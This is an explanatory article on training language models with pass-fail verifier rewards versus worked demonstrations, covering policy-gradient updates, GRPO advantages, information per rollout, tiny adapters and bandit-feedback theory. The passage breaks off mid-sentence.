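# When pass-fail rewards are enough to train a language model, when richer supervision is needed, and how to combine them

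## What are the two kinds of training signal, and what would it mean for one to be enough?

A language model is a program that predicts text by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, in a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but is unreliable at particular tasks. Developers therefore train it again, on much less material, to follow instructions, write working code or solve math problems, in a stage called post-training.

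Post-training needs some signal of what a good response is. One kind is a worked answer, a full correct response written by a person or another model, which the model in training learns to imitate. The other is a pass-fail mark, which an automatic checker gives to the model's own attempt. A worked answer may run to thousands of tokens, while the mark is a single bit. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this source "unreasonably uninformative" given how well training on it works. Nobody yet has a general account of when the mark teaches a model as much as a worked answer would, and stating the question properly takes some definitions.

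### The two objectives

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the following training problem. The pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind speed. An 8-mile-per-hour wind puts 4 pounds of pressure on a 2-square-foot sail. How fast is the wind blowing if it puts 32 pounds on a 4-square-foot sail?

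That text is a prompt, $x$. The model's output, including any working, is a response $y$, made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. The model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, called a policy and written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model generates tokens in order, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

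Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a set $D$ of demonstrations, each a prompt paired with a full correct response, and minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Training on demonstrations applies the next-token loss of pretraining to chosen answers. For the sail problem, a demonstration would show how to find the constant of proportionality, 1/256, reduce the question to $V^3 = 2048$ and take the cube root. Training raises the probability of every token in that text, both the wording and the algebra. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that good demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, and that a fixed set does not adapt when requirements change.

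Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does without the worked text. Its training set typically holds pairs $(x,a)$ of a problem and a short answer, and a verifier $r(y,a)$ returns 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. The probability that one sampled response passes is the pass rate, $\rho_\theta(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(y,a)$. RLVR adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the average pass rate,

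$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\rho_\theta(x,a)\big],$$

which is how Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, write it. Any response that ends in the right answer counts in full, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess earn the same.

### One policy-gradient update

Raising $J$ requires its gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises it fastest. The verifier offers no slope to follow, since its output only jumps between 0 and 1. The way round is an old identity: the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, this turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average over the model's own samples:

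$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, samples a response (a rollout) from the current policy and runs the verifier on it. It then multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by the verifier's mark and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. A pass makes the sampled response more likely, while a fail leaves the parameters unchanged because its mark is zero.

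It is also very noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, ideally the pass rate, from the mark. The difference is called the advantage. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged, and that a good one lowers the variance.

The effect shows up in a toy case where a prompt has only two possible responses, the right one with probability 0.25 and the wrong one with 0.75, and the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the right response. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.75 for the right response and −0.25 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, a pass contributes 0.75 to the update and a fail contributes 0, for an average of 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, a pass contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a fail (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875,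 but the variance falls from about 0.105 to 0.047, and failures now also make the right response more likely. A real model, however, has a vast number of possible wrong responses, and making one of them less likely doesn't determine which other response should become more likely.

### A group of eight

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates the baseline from other attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts, scores them, and gives each one the advantage

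$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's score, $\bar r$ is the average score in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose eight rollouts on the sail problem yield two passes. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, computed by dividing by the group size as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each fail gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two large positive advantages and six small negative ones sum to zero. Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation will produce advantages of 1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of convention among the things that affect the estimate.

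If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every numerator is zero and the prompt provides no training signal in that step. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) For $N$ independent rollouts with pass rate $p$, Song and colleagues give the probability of such a group as $p^N+(1-p)^N$. With eight rollouts, that is about 10% when the pass rate is 25%, and about 92% when it is 1%.

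When only the finished response is scored, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a response gets the constant right and reaches $V^3=2048$ but then takes the cube root incorrectly, training lowers the probability of all its tokens, including those in the correct algebra. The full method also limits how much one update can improve the objective by changing a token's probability, and it penalises drift away from a reference model. The original experiments scored rollouts with a learned reward model. RLVR keeps the formula but replaces that model's score with the verifier's pass-fail result.

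*DeepSeekMath* also writes SFT and GRPO as instances of one gradient formula, a weighted sum of log-probability gradients over tokens. SFT takes its responses from a dataset and gives every token a weight of 1, while GRPO samples responses from the policy and uses essentially the advantage as the weight. On this view, a demonstration is a passing response that someone else has already found. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) bases its theoretical comparison on the same difference, with SFT given correct paths and RLVR having to find them in its own rollouts.

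### From one bit to a full distribution

Worked answers and marks are only two points on a range. The table runs roughly from the poorest signal to the richest.

| Signal | What it would be for the sail problem | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail mark | 0 or 1 on the finished response | Verifier |
| Reference answer | The number on file | Dataset |
| Step marks | Credit for 1/256 and for $V^3=2048$, none for the last line | Person or a trained step-scoring model |
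| Written feedback | "You took a square root at the end" | Person, judge model, compiler |
| Full demonstration | The whole solution, written out | Person or another model |
| Teacher token probabilities | At each position, a probability for every possible next token | Another model, usually stronger |

Written feedback sits in the middle. Song and colleagues argue for it because it can locate an error or suggest a fix and takes less work to produce than a complete solution. At the rich end is *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own rollouts and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a scalar reward provides a fixed number of bits per attempt, while token-level distillation provides a number that grows with the length of the response.

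A pass-fail mark carries at most one bit per attempt, but the number of tokens in a demonstration is a poor measure of how much of the text bears on correctness, because much of the wording could have been different. The ordering can also reverse. For example, a short demonstration that skips the hard step may well be less useful than a sentence of criticism about that step.

### The short label inside the verifier

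RLVR for mathematics usually needs labels. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the standard reward, which is 1 if the response is equivalent to a stored answer and 0 otherwise. The stored answer to the sail problem is 12.8, but the cube root of 2048 is about 12.699. When Wang and colleagues sampled 128 responses from the model before training, 57.8% gave 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% gave 12.8. A strict match with the stored answer would mark the more accurate 57.8% wrong.

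Sometimes the long labels are also available. *DeepSeekMath* took the roughly 144,000 questions for its reinforcement learning stage from its supervised fine-tuning data, which paired problems with solutions.

Other verifiers need no stored answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, includes unit tests among the programs that can act as judge, and a proof checker needs only the statement to prove. *ReSyn* (2026) trains on questions that each come with their own verifier. The work then lies in writing the tests, the formal statement or the checking code. So the practical comparison is usually between a long label and a short label or program, which leaves the model to search for what the long label would have shown it.

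### Enough by which count?

Whether the short label is enough depends on which of five resources one counts. Prompts are the distinct problems in the training set, along with any short answers. Demonstrations are full worked responses. Verifier queries are submissions to the checker, which takes very little computation to compare two numbers but much more to run a test suite. Rollouts are the responses the model generates during training; each usually leads to one query, though a trainer can discard some unchecked. Compute is the processor time for all of this, including any teacher model's. Plain SFT on an existing dataset uses prompts and demonstrations but no rollouts or verifier queries, whereas RLVR uses many rollouts and queries.

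A method can use very little by one of these measures and a lot by another. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by RLVR on a single problem, a different one from the same set as the sail problem. Its score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. Training on one problem reduced the number of prompts and labels more than a thousandfold, but there was no such saving in rollouts. The trainers copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight responses to each copy, for 1,024 rollouts per step and about two million by step 2,000.

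Two more facts make the headline result less impressive. To rank the candidate problems, the researchers first trained on all 1,209 of them for 500 steps, although many problems from the middle and bottom of the ranking also gave gains of around 30 points when used alone. Much of the improvement also came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. The conference abstract of *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports a gain of 8.6 points on MATH500 beyond format correction.

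The number of verifier calls grows just as fast. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets its specification. Training made an estimated 199,662 verifier calls. It sampled eight completions per prompt on each of about thirteen passes through the training set, or roughly a hundred completions per prompt.

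Training signals can also differ in how much compute they need. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of continuing from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. Distillation requires an existing strong teacher, though, and training that teacher also took compute.

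Whether pass-fail training is enough therefore depends on the target accuracy and the resource being counted. It is enough if it reaches that accuracy without using much more of that resource than the best use of richer labels would. Experimenters usually take "much more" to mean exceeding a matched budget, while theorists tend to ask whether the amount needed grows modestly or exponentially with the length of the response. For instance, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) counts reward queries and relates their number to the probability that the model assigns to correct responses before this training begins.

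### The question as statisticians pose it

The May 2026 survey by Maleki and colleagues, in which twelve statisticians review open problems in their field, contrasts the "weak but scalable" feedback of RLVR with the richer labels of SFT. One basic open question it lists is when binary rewards are "statistically sufficient", when richer supervision is "fundamentally necessary", and how to combine the two kinds of training. The survey does not specify which resource to measure or what performance to reach, so a theorem about queries and an experiment about GPU hours can both be partial answers, and neither result would determine the other.

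Statisticians will recognize SFT as maximum likelihood on a fixed sample. In RLVR, by contrast, the parameters vastly outnumber the marks, which are binary and arrive only at the end of a response, and the trainer has to estimate each gradient from a handful of rollouts per prompt. Liu and colleagues observe that when passes are rare, the task resembles rare-event estimation, or a bandit problem (repeated choice among options with unknown rewards) in which almost no option gives a reward. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, a group of eight rollouts contains no pass 99.2% of the time.

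The training data also change as the policy learns, because each new batch of responses is sampled from the updated policy. A policy that has drifted away from a correct approach will seldom sample it, and so will seldom receive the rewards that could bring it back. The objective can differ from $J$ too, because with binary rewards GRPO in effect maximises a transformed version of the pass rate. According to Maleki and colleagues, recent theory gives the first guarantees on sample size, but only in simplified models of text generation, and extending them to group-based methods such as GRPO remains largely open.

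## How much can a single pass or fail teach a model?

A pass-fail mark carries a full bit of information only when its outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. Write $p$ for the pass rate on one prompt. The average information in a mark is then the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A single pass-fail result carries 1 bit on average when the pass rate $p$ is 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits when $p=0.01$, because predicting a fail is then nearly always right. At $p=0.01$, a pass carries $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits and a fail less than 0.02. The information from independent rollouts adds up, so eight of them carry about 0.65 bits in total. But all eight fail about 92% of the time, and GRPO then makes no update. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates the entropy for observed groups of eight as 1.00 bit per rollout with four passes, about 0.81 with two, and about 0.54 with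 one.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, uses this kind of count to bound how much information a whole training run can take from its rewards. The trainer can compute the gradient of a response's log-probability without calling the verifier, so all the information in a policy-gradient update about which responses are correct comes from the advantage, a single number. By the data processing inequality, further computation can't add to that information. At one bit per rollout, about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each therefore supply at most 320,000 bits.

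The article is mainly about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each one, the product of two thin matrices. At rank 1, where each thin matrix is a single row or column, a LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B still has about three million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits the marks can provide. A rank-1 LoRA should therefore be able to store everything the model can learn from the marks. In reinforcement learning on two sets of math problems, it reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole model. In supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

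The limit of roughly one bit per rollout applies to policy gradients. Thinking Machines acknowledges that other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as training a model to predict its environment, might extract more information. A rollout can also provide less than one bit, and a policy that never passes gets no information from its rewards, however many rollouts it produces.

### What a demonstration's extra bits are for

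By the same measure, a demonstration contains far more information than a pass-fail mark. Typical training text gives a language model about one bit per token, so a 1,000-token solution holds roughly 1,000 bits, about as much as 12,000 marks at a pass rate of 1%. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) discusses how RLVR can work when a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens may earn a single reward.

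Part of the answer is that few of the demonstration's bits concern correctness. Suppose a model that passes 1% of the time could discard its failures and keep the relative probabilities of its passing responses. Each passing response would become 100 times as likely, a change of $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits for the whole response, whatever its length. The other 990 or so bits in the demonstration specify one of many acceptable solutions, including its wording, method and order of steps. This calculation doesn't help when the model gives practically no probability to any correct response, because a demonstration then contains something the model would not find by sampling.

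### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. If pass-fail training has little to store, it should still work when very few parameters are trained, and imitation should struggle. They reason that $k$ rollouts on a prompt provide at most $k\cdot H(p)$ useful bits, and that everything else in the rollouts is noise. Training can separate out this noise because the features of a response that matter for correctness correlate with the reward, while the rest average out as the model keeps sampling. SFT has no signal for which features of a demonstration matter, so it has to store the wording as well as the algebra.

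To shrink the storage they built TinyLoRA, which changes a frozen weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from factoring $W$ and keeping its strongest directions, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$. Different layers can share these numbers, so the update to the whole model can have as few as one parameter. Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take 26 bytes.

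The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, which has 7,500 grade-school word problems for training. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with an exact-match reward, four rollouts per problem and three passes through the data. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates, kept the best at each update size and averaged over three random seeds.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
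|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the reinforcement learning scores, and it worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Training even a single parameter with reinforcement learning raised the score by about four points.

The pass-fail marks on the run's 90,000 rollouts carried at most 90,000 bits, but the thirteen 16-bit numbers it trained can hold only 208 bits. That seems too few for a model to learn arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for example towards longer answers.

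Much of the 15-point gain may come from how well the prompt and answer format suited the untrained model. In a second set of experiments, with harder training problems and different settings, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training thirteen parameters raised it to 91.8%. Harder tests such as MATH500 are better evidence. There, training thirteen parameters raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 78.2%.

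The number of parameters needed also depends on the model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many as Llama models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics. The comparison with SFT changes both the training signal and the source of the text, since the SFT runs used text that the model had not written. Morris and colleagues note that the results might differ if the model trained on its own outputs.

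### Small updates and performance on new problems

A model that can differ from its starting point in only a few ways has little room to memorise its training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make this precise. Suppose that the compressed update takes $C$ bits and that the trainer has $m$ prompts and tests the finished model on $n$ rollouts for each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pass rate on new prompts from the same distribution is no lower than the measured pass rate on the training prompts minus

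$$\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a 5,000-bit update with 64 rollouts per prompt and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty is about 7 percentage points with 456,285 prompts, the size of their mathematics set. With GSM8K's 7,500 prompts, it would be 54 points, which is too large to be useful. If 208 bits fully described a thirteen-parameter update, the penalty with those 7,500 prompts would be about 12 points.

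Guarantees of this kind exist for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the starting model's measured accuracy and 6–11% below the trained model's. These are the first such bounds for RLVR at the billion-parameter scale that are strong enough to be informative, but they no longer apply if the model is deployed on a different mix of problems.

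Zhu, Alur and Kang used pass-fail rewards only indirectly to train the compact models. They first trained a larger adapter by RLVR, then used it as the teacher for a TinyLoRA student in on-policy distillation. They could do this because the bound does not depend on how the update is found. When they trained the tiny adapter on pass-fail rewards alone, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15% on average.

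That result complicates the explanation by Morris and colleagues, because a teacher's token probabilities carry far more information than a pass-fail mark, yet a tiny adapter learned better from them. In distillation the student learns from text it wrote itself, whereas in the thirteen-parameter SFT runs it imitated someone else's. When the update is small, learning from its own text may matter as much as receiving few bits.

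A gain in accuracy also doesn't measure how much information the marks supplied. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) assigned rewards at random, so the marks carried no information about correctness. They trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 2.9. When the rollouts came from the earlier checkpoint, one run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Picking the best of 16 runs by test score also adds information about correctness, though at most four bits.

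The starting model matters just as much when rewards are accurate. Mao and colleagues gave the same training to two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other reached 55%.

### How much weight each prompt gets

The effect of a mark also depends on how the algorithm weights it. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular methods maximize the same kind of objective, the average over prompts of $h(p)$, where $p$ is the model's current pass rate on a prompt and $h$ is some increasing function. By the chain rule, each prompt contributes $h'(p)\,\nabla p$ to the gradient, so $h'(p)$ is the weight on a prompt with pass rate $p$.

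| Method | $h(p)$ | Slope | At $p=0.01$ | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, idealised | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | about 10 | 2 | about 10 |
| Logarithm | $\ln p$ | $1/p$ | 100 | 2 | about 1 |

Raising the pass rate on one prompt from 50% to 100% counts fifty times as much as raising it from 1% to 2% on another under the linear objective, but the two improvements count equally under the logarithm. GRPO's weighting of hard prompts falls between these two, but it also puts extra weight on prompts the model has nearly mastered.

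GRPO's slopes in the table assume a very large group. Davis and Recht give a formula for finite groups, and for eight rollouts the slope is about 2.6 at a pass rate of 1% and 1.9 at 50%. GRPO loses most of its extra emphasis on hard prompts at this group size, because most groups for those prompts contain no pass and produce no update.

The logarithm runs into the same difficulty. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method, MaxRL, that approaches the logarithm as the number of rollouts grows. It starts from the series

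$$\ln p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ rollouts all fail. Keeping only the first term leaves $p-1$, which is the ordinary reward objective up to a constant. Keeping $T$ terms gives an objective with slope

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p},$$

the logarithm's slope multiplied by the probability that at least one of $T$ rollouts passes.

REINFORCE adds up the log-probability gradients of the passing rollouts and divides by the number of rollouts. MaxRL divides by the number of passes instead, and skips the prompt if there are none. With $N$ rollouts, the result is on average exactly the gradient of the $N$-term objective. (The version used in the experiments also subtracts a baseline, which removes one term from the objective.) At a pass rate of 1%, the slope is 1 with one rollout, 7.7 with eight, about 15 with 16 and about 72 with 128, and it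 approaches 100 as rollouts are added. At a pass rate of 50%, the limit is 2, and eight rollouts already give 1.99. Adding rollouts therefore changes the objective in MaxRL, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces the noise.

With a uniform budget of 16 rollouts, a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets about 15% of the weight that the logarithm would give it, while a prompt with a 50% pass rate gets nearly all of it. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by moving rollouts from easy prompts to hard ones.

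Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other $h$ to plain $p$. With a single question, maximizing any increasing $h$ is the same as maximizing $p$. With many questions, if the model is flexible enough and reaches the best possible policy, it passes them all under any $h$. They compare the argument over GRPO and REINFORCE to the old one over which loss function is best for classifiers, where the answer depends on the task.

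Real training stops well short of the best possible policy, though, and the MaxRL experiments show large differences between methods during training. One experiment trained an image classifier, where exact maximum likelihood can be computed for comparison. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low initial pass rates, while MaxRL with enough rollouts closely followed exact maximum likelihood. On procedurally generated mazes, MaxRL with four rollouts per prompt beat RLOO, a version of REINFORCE with a baseline, even when RLOO used 128.

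MaxRL's advantage can take time to appear. When used to train a small language model, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes through GSM8K, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. On larger math models, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1 and had a clearer lead when the model could make many attempts.

### Imitating correct responses as a lower bound

The logarithm is also where RLVR meets SFT. Suppose a fixed model $\pi_0$ with pass rate $p_0$ generates responses to a prompt, a verifier throws out the failures, and the trainer fine-tunes a model $\pi_\theta$ on the rest. The pass rate $p_\theta$ of the model in training satisfies

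$$p_\theta \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[r(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big],$$

with equality if $\pi_0$ can produce every correct response that $\pi_\theta$ can. Any positive number $u$ is at least $1+\ln u$, and the two are equal only at $u=1$. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities gives

$$p_\theta \;\ge\; p_0 + p_0\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0,\ \text{pass}}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y)-\ln\pi_0(y)\big].$$

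Training can change only one term on the right, the average of $\ln\pi_\theta(y)$ over passing responses, which is the negative of the SFT loss. Lowering the SFT loss on filtered responses therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on a bound of this type from older work on reward-weighted regression. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) states the bound without the additive constant. Its right-hand side is then never positive, so the inequality is trivially true, but it leads to the same SFT objective.

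The bound is exact at the start, when $\pi_\theta=\pi_0$. Its gradient there is the REINFORCE gradient without a baseline, so the first step of filtered SFT is, on average, a reinforcement learning step. The bound loosens as the model moves away from $\pi_0$. If $\pi_\theta$ learned to reproduce the passing responses perfectly, each would be $1/p_0$ times as likely as before. The true pass rate would then be 1, but the lower bound would be $p_0(1+\ln(1/p_0))$, which is 0.60 for $p_0=0.25$ and 0.056 for $p_0=0.01$.

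The bound is usually uninformative for demonstrations written by people. If every demonstration is correct, $p_0=1$ and the guaranteed minimum is 1 minus the average amount by which the writers' log-probability for the whole response exceeds the model's. Over hundreds of tokens, that gap can easily exceed 1, making the guaranteed minimum negative.

One remedy is to sample again from the updated model, which makes the bound exact again. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that without negative examples, the objective keeps the model close to the distribution that produced the data, which limits progress before the next round of sampling. Another remedy is to reweight the examples. Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each demonstration's loss by the probability the model currently gives it, and Zhu, Su and colleagues prove that this tightens the bound. But training then concentrates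 on fewer and fewer examples, so they add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Llama-2-7B averaged 31.4% on medical tests before training. After training on 10,000 medical questions, it averaged 33.4% with plain SFT, 29.2% with reweighting alone and 42.0% with reweighting and the penalty.

Imitation can also reproduce what a model learned through reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved all the rollouts from 1,000 steps of MaxRL on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on these rollouts in their original order, one update per batch, including the failures and without using any pass-fail marks. The copy's accuracy followed the original learning curve with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 points across four benchmarks. When the rollouts were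 used in reverse order, the MATH500 score rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as training reached the early batches.

On a set of logic puzzles, the starting model scored 71.9 points below the one trained with reinforcement learning. Training the starting model repeatedly to imitate only the last batch of 4,096 rollouts cut the gap to 0.9. A smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, needed the last 50 batches to come equally close on GSM8K. Sheng and colleagues infer that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a better distribution of responses, and comparatively little into learning from it. By the end of their run, the information from about four million pass-fail marks had shaped the text of the rollouts, so a model could learn it through ordinary imitation.

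## How does the number of checks depend on what the model can already do?

Theorists studied how much a classifier loses by learning from right-or-wrong feedback well before anyone trained a language model on it. The learner sees examples one at a time and assigns each to one of $k$ classes. With full information, it then sees the true class, whereas with bandit feedback it finds out only whether its guess was right. Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari (2008), in *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction*, were motivated by web users' clicks. A click shows that the site guessed well, but a missing click doesn't show what the user wanted.

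A simple argument shows why bandit feedback can lead to more mistakes. Suppose the learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is always right, and predicts the class that gets the most votes from the rules not yet eliminated. With full information, every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, because the true class got at most half the votes. With bandit feedback, a mistake eliminates only the rules that voted for the wrong guess, which may be as few as one in $k$, where $k$ is the number of classes. For 1,024 rules and ten classes, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes with full information and at most 65 with bandit feedback.

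The increase is never much larger than this. Daniely and Halbertal (2013) proved in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* that, for any set of rules that contains a perfect one, bandit feedback multiplies the best achievable number of mistakes by at most $8k\log k$. For some sets the factor is at least $(k-1)/2$, because the examples have nothing in common and the learner has to find each one's class by trial and error. According to *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024), the factor is also about $k$ when examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, as training prompts usually are. A factor of ten may be acceptable, but $k$ can exceed 10,000, as in the example of labelling ImageNet photographs given in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024).

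Computation adds another difficulty. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and some linear scoring rule of length 1 scores the true class higher than every other class by at least $\gamma$. With full information, the Perceptron algorithm makes on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ mistakes. Kakade and colleagues adapted it to bandit feedback as the Banditron, which is fast but has a mistake bound that grows with the square root of the number of examples. They also found an algorithm with a bound of about $k^2/\gamma^2$, and Daniely and Halbertal later showed that about $k/\gamma^2$ is possible and nearly optimal, but both algorithms are too slow to use.

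### One correct response among many

A whole response can be treated as a single label. If it has $N$ tokens with $k$ options each, there are $k^N$ possible labels, so the factor of $k$ becomes $k^N$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu work out how much a good starting model reduces this factor.

They study a simplified language model in which

$$p_w(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\ \propto\ \exp\big(\langle w,\phi(x,y_{\le i})\rangle\big).$$

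The function $\phi$ turns the prompt and the text so far into a fixed list of numbers, and training adjusts only the weights $w$. This resembles training the last layer of a network with the rest frozen. Each prompt has exactly one correct response $y^*(x)$. An ideal set of weights gives the correct next token a score at least $\gamma$ higher than every alternative, as long as the earlier tokens are correct.

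SFT does well here. To bring the chance of a wrong response on a new prompt down to $\varepsilon$, it needs roughly $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ demonstrations, and no method can manage with substantially fewer in the worst case. The length of the response enters only through a logarithm, provided the learning rate adapts to the size of the gradient. With a fixed learning rate, the bound is $N$ times larger. (All the counts in this comparison leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

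The RLVR version is REINFORCE without a baseline. Only the response that a demonstration would have contained can pass, so training takes an SFT step when the sampled response passes and otherwise makes no update. If the sampled response is correct with probability $\alpha$, training needs about $1/\alpha$ times as many prompts as SFT, for a total of about $1/(\alpha\gamma^2\varepsilon)$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu obtain their SFT bound as the special case in which the sampler always produces the correct response.

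In practice $\alpha$ varies from prompt to prompt, and the prompts with the lowest values determine how much accuracy is affordable. The paper captures this with the likelihood quantile of a starting model $q$,

$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)=\sup\big\{\alpha:\ \Pr_x\big[q(y^*(x)\mid x)\le\alpha\big]\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

The likelihood quantile is the model's lowest chance of success on any prompt left after we set aside the hardest fraction $\varepsilon$. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 90% of prompts, once in a hundred tries on another 6%, and once in a million on the last 4%. Its likelihood quantile is 0.5 at $\varepsilon=12\%$, 0.01 at $\varepsilon=5\%$, and one in a million at $\varepsilon=2\%$. Going from 5% error to 2% makes each search ten thousand times longer.

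### Prompts and queries

A trainer who takes one rollout per prompt throws away every prompt on which that rollout fails. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu avoid the waste with a procedure they call best-of-$m$ exploration:

1. Sample one response from the current model and check it.
2. If it fails, sample from a half-and-half mixture of the starting model and uniformly random tokens.
3. Stop at the first pass, or after $m$ tries in total, and update on the result.

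With $m$ set to about $1/\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)$, and never more than $k^N$, training takes roughly $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ prompts and

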